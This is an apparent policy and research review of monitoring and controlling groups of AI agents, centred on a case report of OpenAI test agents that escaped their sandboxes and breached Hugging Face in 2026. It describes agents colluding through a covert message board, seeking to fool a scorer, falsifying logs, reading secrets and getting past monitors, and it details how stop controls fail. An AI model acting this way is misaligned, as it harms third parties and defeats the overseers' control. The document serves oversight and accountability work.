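Written reasoning may also become less informative to monitors as models improve, because models can work out more internally. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

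Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that use activations, as the probes for collusion do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its tools, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a set of activations into a short text, and the second reconstructs the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about what the model was computing.

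In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning would have missed them. But the tool's training rewards descriptions for helping the second copy, not directly for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, which a monitor may not have time for while an agent is working. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

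Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories regularly publish measurements of how well they oversee their agents, and includes Anthropic's first such measurements. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its internal risk teams, so they can verify such figures and report incidents.

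### Misbehaviour found so far

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gathered them for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done.

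In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

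The count of 44 incidents can't be used as a rate or to compare companies. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations, where it selected the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Anthropic may account for so many only because it publishes more.

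*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimates rates of misalignment from 8,600 real transcripts, taken from the researchers' own coding agents and from a public collection called SWE-chat. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission. In 1.8%, it seriously oversold its work, for instance by declaring an unfinished task done. These rates depend heavily on the accuracy of the judges that graded the transcripts. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of the sessions without this behavior, about half of the 1.9% would be false alarms.

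METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The Decoder reports that the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also check whether several copies of a model had colluded. A full investigation could take months.

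### Knowing which agent did what

Investigating a group of agents is much easier if the operator has prepared for it. Each agent needs its own account and credentials. If the requester, approver and payer all log in as "finance-bot", engineers can't tell from the log which one approved an invoice, or withdraw one agent's access without cutting off all three. Each message and tool call should also carry the number of the task that led to it, so that engineers can trace a bad payment back through the payer and the orchestrator to the email that started it.

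The log should also record versions, because a test result applies only to the combination of model, prompts, tools and permissions that the testers used. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex and noted that OpenAI had just released a new version of its automatic reviewer, which could change the results. A company that wants to rely on its tests should release exactly the version it tested and keep the previous version ready in case the new one fails.

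### Stopping a whole group

If an operator notices bad payments and cancels the orchestrator at 10:00, a payment agent that received its last instruction at 9:59 may still pay another invoice at 10:01 because the cancellation never reached it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which measures how the stop controls of agent frameworks behave, calls this a cancellation orphan. The problem first appeared about forty years ago, when programs began to call procedures on other computers, which could keep working after the caller had stopped.

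Common frameworks handle stopping in very different ways, according to a comparison in *Airlock* (2026):

| Software | How to stop it | What can happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | No stop or cancel command, only limits on time and number of steps | Agents carry on until they finish or reach a limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Cancel a run immediately or after the current turn | Tools that run synchronously are not stopped |
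| Semantic Kernel (Microsoft) | Cancel the group's run (an experimental feature) or stop the underlying software | Agents that already have their messages continue |
| Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools | Send a request to cancel | The recipient may ignore the request |

Orphans are one way stopping can fail. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists three others that researchers have demonstrated in agent frameworks. A "timeout zombie" is a call that continues after the system has stopped waiting for it. For example, a payment might go through after the payer has reported that it failed. In replayed execution, an action runs again after a restart. CrewAI's replay function repeats every later task, so the company could pay an invoice twice. In sibling leakage, one branch of the work stops but a parallel branch keeps acting.

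AI safety researchers have long studied how to build agents that don't resist being switched off, but *Stop Means Stop* points out that even such an agent can cause harm if the software around it fails to hold back the parallel branches.

The remedy is to enforce the stop outside the agent framework, where actions take effect. For the company, that is the gate in its payment tool. The operator's stop at 10:00 marks the task's authority as withdrawn, so the gate blocks the payment at 10:01 even though the payer never received the stop. The gate should also block repeats of payments it has already made, so that a replay doesn't pay twice. Agents may keep reasoning and writing messages for a while after the stop, but they can no longer make payments.

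When several outside services are involved, the operator must confirm that each has closed its gate and that no message still in transit between them can trigger an action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* presents a protocol for this. The protocol also lets shared work continue if someone else has independently authorised it. If two departments use the same payer, stopping one department's task need not stop the other's. No gate can stop a transfer that has already left the bank, so the company would have to ask for its money back.

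These methods are new, and researchers have tried them on fairly small groups of agents. *Airlock* reports a stress test with 63 agents, while OpenAI ran about 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem.

### A review of 38 studies

Published research gives operators little basis for choosing safeguards. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents may do. They found 71 distinct records and included 38. They rated the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine. Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each of four problems: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data.

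No claim kept its "High" rating. Two ended at "Moderate" and seven at "Very Low", a rating that means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the claims about agents' perfect compliance under AgentSpec and Agent-C, ProbGuard's early warnings, and the verifier tax.

The two better-supported claims don't help an operator much. In a 2024 study, none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases, but this is weak evidence about current models. Language models also write temporal-logic formulas with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether the formulas have the intended meaning.

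Even the two "Moderate" ratings may be too high. Both claims started at "High" and lost one level, but GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues advise readers who prefer that stricter standard to lower every rating by one level, but the two starting points are two levels apart. Under the stricter standard, both claims would be "Very Low", like the rest.

The review also finds that researchers have neglected collusion and other problems between agents. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems it compares, only Agentproof addresses such problems, and only partly. The two included studies that verify multi-agent systems treat the whole group as a single process, which hides much of what can go wrong between agents working at the same time. Some of this gap may come from the search, since none of its eight phrases contained "multi-agent" or "collusion".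 The review omits NARCBench, which appeared a month before the search, but NARCBench tests detection and so does not fill the gap in enforcement.

One person selected the studies and did not keep a record of each rejected paper. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and independently screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.81). All three judged that three of the 38 included studies did not meet the review's criteria, and that 11 relevant studies were missing, ten of which had been available at the time of the first search. Nobody reread the full papers or extracted their results a second time.

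That last step matters because at least one of the extracted results is wrong. The review reports a task completion rate of 80.4% for ProbGuard's household agent, but that figure is relative to the agent's completion rate without a monitor. The review also lists ProbGuard's computing overhead as unreported, although the ProbGuard paper gives it in milliseconds. Because the review covers only published papers, it leaves out the laboratories' internal monitoring systems, which protect some of the largest groups of agents in use.

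## Case report: the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had network controls, security alerts and on-call staff, and some of its employees had already seen agents communicating without permission. Two detailed reports, both published on 26 August, make the case unusually good evidence about how monitoring works in practice. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is by METR, two of whose staff investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

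### The assumption that failed

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a practice program through a particular vulnerability. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and meant to work in isolation.

The sandboxes could all reach the same internal service for installing software, and agents found a way to leave each other messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through flaws in the shared service and got into Hugging Face with leaked credentials and flaws in its software. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face reconstructed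 around 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

Isolation was also necessary for the test scores to be valid. Within hours, the group had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so every agent on the message board could have used this method to get full marks. OpenAI would then have overestimated its models' abilities, and 1,200 results that looked independent would have had a common cause.

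The agents did not know how lenient the scorer was. They expected it to check how they had got their answers, and they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and most agents mentioned both motives. If METR is right, a monitor designed to catch agents stealing answers could have missed many of the attackers.

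### Impossible tasks, long runs and fewer safeguards

No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. This is higher than the 22% of tasks that were never solved, possibly because some of the "solved" tasks were solved by cheating.

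OpenAI also let many of the agents run for days, and let some do far more reasoning than its products allow. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to join the message board.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents also ran without the system prompts and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

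OpenAI's own findings make it hard to accept its claim that the incident was "an outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of circumstances. The company says that at the scale of its training it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Agents had been leaving each other notes in training runs since May. In one of the runs that produced the research model, serious unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply, and training sometimes rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI discovered these patterns only when it reviewed the training records after the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during tests.

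### What OpenAI noticed and what it did

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | None mentioned in its report |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
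| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brought down the shared service; after an alert, staff found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
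| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and cut off the agents' network access |
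| 25 July | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | Staff had found another version from the same model family | Shut it down |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

### Missing escalation and missing detection

Until 7 July, OpenAI's main problem was escalation. The employees who saw the message board in May and those who investigated the alert on 27 June had the right information. The June investigators also identified the test that produced the activity. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed the decision to let that test continue.

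A plausible reason for the decision is that hacking is expected in a hacking test, so staff may have seen the agents' activity as a strange way of doing the task rather than a sign that the agents had escaped their limits. The response to the outage in early July had a similar weakness. Engineers fixed the flaws they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the message board or its significance. OpenAI therefore restarted the tests with agents that still behaved the same way, and within about a day the agents had found another flaw and another way to communicate.

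From 8 to 19 July, the problem was detection. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) points out that OpenAI did not know of the break-in until a week after it happened. The alert on 19 July concerned agent activity inside OpenAI's own systems, separate from the break-in, and OpenAI made the connection the next day by comparing notes with Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have had to wait for Hugging Face to trace the attack. Hugging Face could perhaps have done so, because its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

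Staff also acted more slowly than the agents on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". There may have been more such signals than its report describes. In a letter to the company, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asks how it failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages its agents posted on public websites over several weeks. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that related incidents "have been happening for a while".

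### Would other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' actions, and that the classifiers it had switched off would have marked their work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is reassuring for customers, but it doesn't settle how to run such a test safely. The tasks in ExploitGym require hacking, so a classifier that blocks hacking would block the intended solutions as well as the attack on Hugging Face.

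OpenAI also ran new tests of its models with the instructions and software that surround them in its products. In preliminary experiments, their tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. This would help a great deal, but a few agents can still make a discovery that all the others can use. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, though with far fewer helpers.

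The automatic reviewer, which resembles the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. The report does not give the number of runs or the number of harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. Without the second number, it is unclear whether the reviewer would be usable in a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI's most important claim is that its present chain-of-thought monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. That would probably have been early enough to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps not everyone else. On 9 July, about 44 hours before the first breach of Hugging Face, agents broke into software that another organisation was running on the cloud service Modal. A page 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach, for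 example, would have come too late to prevent this.

OpenAI ran the tests behind all these claims after it knew what had happened, and it says it used hindsight to make its reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A known attack is much easier to recognise than a new one, and the next group of agents may coordinate differently or write less openly about what it is doing. A fairer test would use attacks that the monitor's developers had never seen. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and discovered a number of new vulnerabilities. The summary appeared in October, after OpenAI had announced its improvements.

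### The 30-minute rule and other changes

Before the incident, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring concentrated on employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI has since expanded it to the training and testing of its frontier models. The company now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

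The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June, staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe. But people who regard hacking as normal in a hacking test might give such an alert a low rating. OpenAI is developing a list of triggers that would reduce this risk. The list includes attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

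The news site CyberScoop describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's report, it is up to staff. The company is still working on software that would end a test if nobody answers a page. It is also building a tool to stop all tests of a given kind at once, which could have shortened the delay on 19 July.

False alarms could make the rule hard to follow. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert about 1 in 1,000 of them each day. Staff would have 20 false alerts to handle a day, which would take up to ten hours. At 1 in 100, there would be 200 false alerts and up to 100 hours of work a day. Staff would then either pause tests constantly or start dismissing alerts without checking them properly. OpenAI has not given a false-alarm rate for the system.

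The other main change is to the research environment. OpenAI is cutting the agents' network access, adding separate layers of isolation, and using its own models to search regularly for weaknesses. The new design assumes that agents may take over any single machine or service, so one failure should no longer be enough to let them out.

### How METR and Redwood investigated

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the main message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and its unedited reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, one person reading day and night would need more than 20 years to finish them.

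They therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. When an attacking agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

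Because GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered some of the attackers, METR could not rule out that the analysis was deliberately misleading, though it found no case of this. Having a model from another company repeat part of the work would have reduced the risk.

The investigators checked whether their data were complete, using a method that other investigations could copy. They picked messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. During the second visit, when they had about 285 transcripts, they could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in it. The sample came only from the main board, so it could not show how much the agents communicated elsewhere, but separate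 searches suggested that only a small share of their communication happened there.

The investigators learned only during their third visit, from the additional transcripts, that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records of their own actions. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they found were small experiments, but their search missed some, and more skilful changes would have been harder to spot. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity for technical reasons.

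OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since the altered results were in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. Perhaps the monitors use other logs, or OpenAI was referring only to attempts to change existing records, which METR also believes failed. The difference matters because a monitor that reads falsified results may approve something that never happened.

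### Scope, redactions and criticism

METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions about what the agents did and why. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later, so it excluded the first message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The investigators could not run the research model themselves and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Their work therefore neither supports nor contradicts OpenAI's claims about what its safeguards would have caught.

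OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and took out some figures to protect its intellectual property. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also says its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text, though it stands by the conclusions.

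Blumenthal accuses OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asks whether it withheld information from the investigators. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, nobody has examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt the agents received. According to METR's description of the prompt, the agents were to use only the specified vulnerability, and any other approach would count as a failure.

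These criticisms are fair, but OpenAI was more open than the original plan required. It had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. The exercise's value still depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because the investigators would have missed the falsified records if the company had refused the third visit. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack is an important complement because it relies on evidence that OpenAI did not control.

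### Which checks could have caught the agents

A formal check of the design could have found the message channel before any agent did. Engineers would have had to list every place where one agent can write and another can read. A program could then have shown that the agents were not isolated, because they all used the same service. But the check would not have found the agents' route to the internet, which depended on flaws that nobody knew about. To cover such flaws, engineers have to assume that agents can take over any service they can reach. The agents are then isolated only if no such service has a path to the internet or to other agents.

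A runtime monitor could have checked the rule "no agent reads what another agent has written". But it would have needed a log showing which agent wrote each entry, and many agents shared credentials until early July. A much simpler monitor that counted entries would probably have been enough, because agents posted more than a million messages and pieces of files to the main board in about five days.

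OpenAI's network controls stopped the agents from connecting to the internet directly, but the agents got around them by having the shared service connect for them.

Testing before release would not have prevented the attack, because the attack happened during a test, and the main model was never going to be released. Tests of single agents would also have missed much of the behaviour. METR found that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent probably could not have managed alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. To reveal this behaviour, a test would need many agents, impossible tasks and a shared service in a sealed environment. The training runs in May came close to such a test, but OpenAI did not act on the results.

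Probes of the models' internal activations might have helped, since OpenAI could record these for its own models. But nobody had instructed these agents to collude, and probes have not yet reliably detected uninstructed collusion.

Reading the agents' reasoning was the most promising check. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and many others acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. They often wrote about evading automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. OpenAI already had this technique but had mostly not applied it to research tests.

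The agents could not be relied on to do a monitor's job. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and a few others limited what they did. METR searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none tried.

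## Whether checks should come before wider deployment

Most safety rules for AI take effect when a company releases a model to the public. The attack on Hugging Face, however, came from an internal test, and most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. People who want checks before wider deployment therefore have to say whether that means before public release, before internal use, or before any test in which many agents run together.

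### What the rules cover now

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general requirement for prior checks. Before selling "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, providers will have to show that the systems meet standards for risk management, logging and human oversight. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has postponed this duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in certain listed fields. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028. The payment company would probably be exempt even then, because the listed fields include employment, education and access to essential services but not paying suppliers.

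The Act also sets duties for general-purpose models, which the delay left largely unchanged. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to HaystackID, the EU AI Office's full enforcement role begins on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice for these developers lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the tendencies they should consider. However, the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's test.

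California's SB 53 covers internal use, but it mainly requires companies to disclose what they do. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which places most duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. No official has to approve a model or a test in advance. The law defines its risks and incidents by what "a frontier model" does, and sets no separate rules for many copies working together.

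A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit the deception and in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

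Mission Local reports that a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had also concluded, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that OpenAI was arguably free not to report it. One of their doubts was whether the agents had deceived anyone, since the agents might simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. METR later reported that agents had looked for ways to fool the scorer and had falsified some records of their own actions, which makes deception much easier to establish. It is harder to establish whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need the details of an incident to judge this, so it makes little sense to make reporting depend on the answer.

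New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition can cover an internal incident, because it doesn't require the model to be public, but it too concerns a single model, which leaves the same gap in both laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

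Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, deals with groups of agents more directly. It advises organisations to test agents both individually and together, introduce them gradually, and keep monitoring them. It covers agents that organisations build for their own use and those they buy. The framework is voluntary, as is the work of NIST, which started an initiative in early 2026 on agent standards for security, identity and how agents from different developers connect.

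| Rules | Binding | Check before release | Internal use | Interactions between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Partly, with an exemption for testing before release | Only in the voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer's own assessment, with a published summary | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries | No specific rules |
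| New York's and Illinois's laws | Yes | Safety frameworks | Incidents can count without a release | Incident definition refers to one model |
| Singapore's framework | No | Recommends tests | Yes | Yes |
| NIST's initiative | No | None | Standards could apply | Some work on connections and identity |

California may soon require more. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the governor told state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state has also adopted laws that set standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a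 way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the attack.

### A lawsuit and a shelved release

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. It argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

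The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

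If the state wins, companies will have a strong reason to secure their internal tests. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a general law doesn't specify which checks would have been enough. The size of the penalty is also hard to predict. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant. If a court counted each of the 700 attacking agents as one violation, a defendant would owe $1.75 million, which is very little for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be enormous. Bonta also wants the company to change the practices he calls risky and give up the profits from them.

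OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can hold back a model without a legal order. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision in late September, before a release planned for October. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer intends. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed the limits of its task. Shelving it probably meant giving up better performance, since Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help.

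Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A company that sets its own bar can interpret it generously or lower it when a competitor gets ahead. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. SB 53 helps by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, but it also gives the developer a reason to write the framework vaguely.

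Requiring checks only before public release would also not have helped prevent the July attack, though requiring them for internal work might have. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on an earlier Astra model until it had stronger security controls, after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattack capability.

### The case for checking first

The most ambitious proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful systems to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, which has three parts:

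- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model, and which others can check.

For the payment company, the world model would cover the agents' possible messages, the delays between them, the approval records and the bank. The specification would include "no payment before approval". The certificate could be a complete proof that the system meets the specification, or a proof that the chance of a violation stays below some limit. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't give this kind of assurance for a very capable system or one that works in critical settings, because the tests may miss the situation in which it fails.

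Other authors ask for less than a proof. They want a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and other hazardous industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

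The payment company could make the first argument about its requester, which has no access to money, and the second about its payer, which can pay only through a gate. It would also need an argument about the whole group, since a requester that can't pay may still be able to mislead the payer. Arguments like these are more useful than a list of passed tests because a reviewer can see which claim each piece of evidence supports and which claims have no support.

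A safety case also moves the burden of proof to the developer. When OpenAI's staff traced the message board to the cybersecurity test on 27 June, they let the test continue. If they had needed a safety case to continue, they would have had to explain why agents that were supposed to be isolated could talk to each other, and why this was harmless. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule places a similar burden on its staff, though only after an alert.

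Checking before wider deployment matters most when harm is irreversible. A bank may be able to recover a bad payment, but Hugging Face can't undo the exposure of a private code repository. For much larger harms, such as a power grid collapsing in winter, nobody could treat the first failure as evidence for improving the next version.

There is also an economic argument for making the duty a legal one. Suppose a check would cost the payment company €50,000, including €30,000 from delaying the launch. The check would cut the chance of a €500,000 loss from 20% to 5%, saving €75,000 on average, so it is worth doing. But if suppliers would bear €400,000 of that loss, the company would save only €15,000 on average and would have a financial reason to skip the check. A law can correct this by requiring the check or by making the company pay for the suppliers' losses. The second option works only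 if the company can afford to pay, which it couldn't for a catastrophe.

### What aviation did before use

Supporters of prior checks often point to aviation, where companies can't simply try a new system on passengers. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a good test of the comparison because researchers applied formal proof to it and it involves several decision-makers. If two planes get too close, a unit in each instructs its pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing one of these. The units exchange messages so that they don't send both planes the same way.

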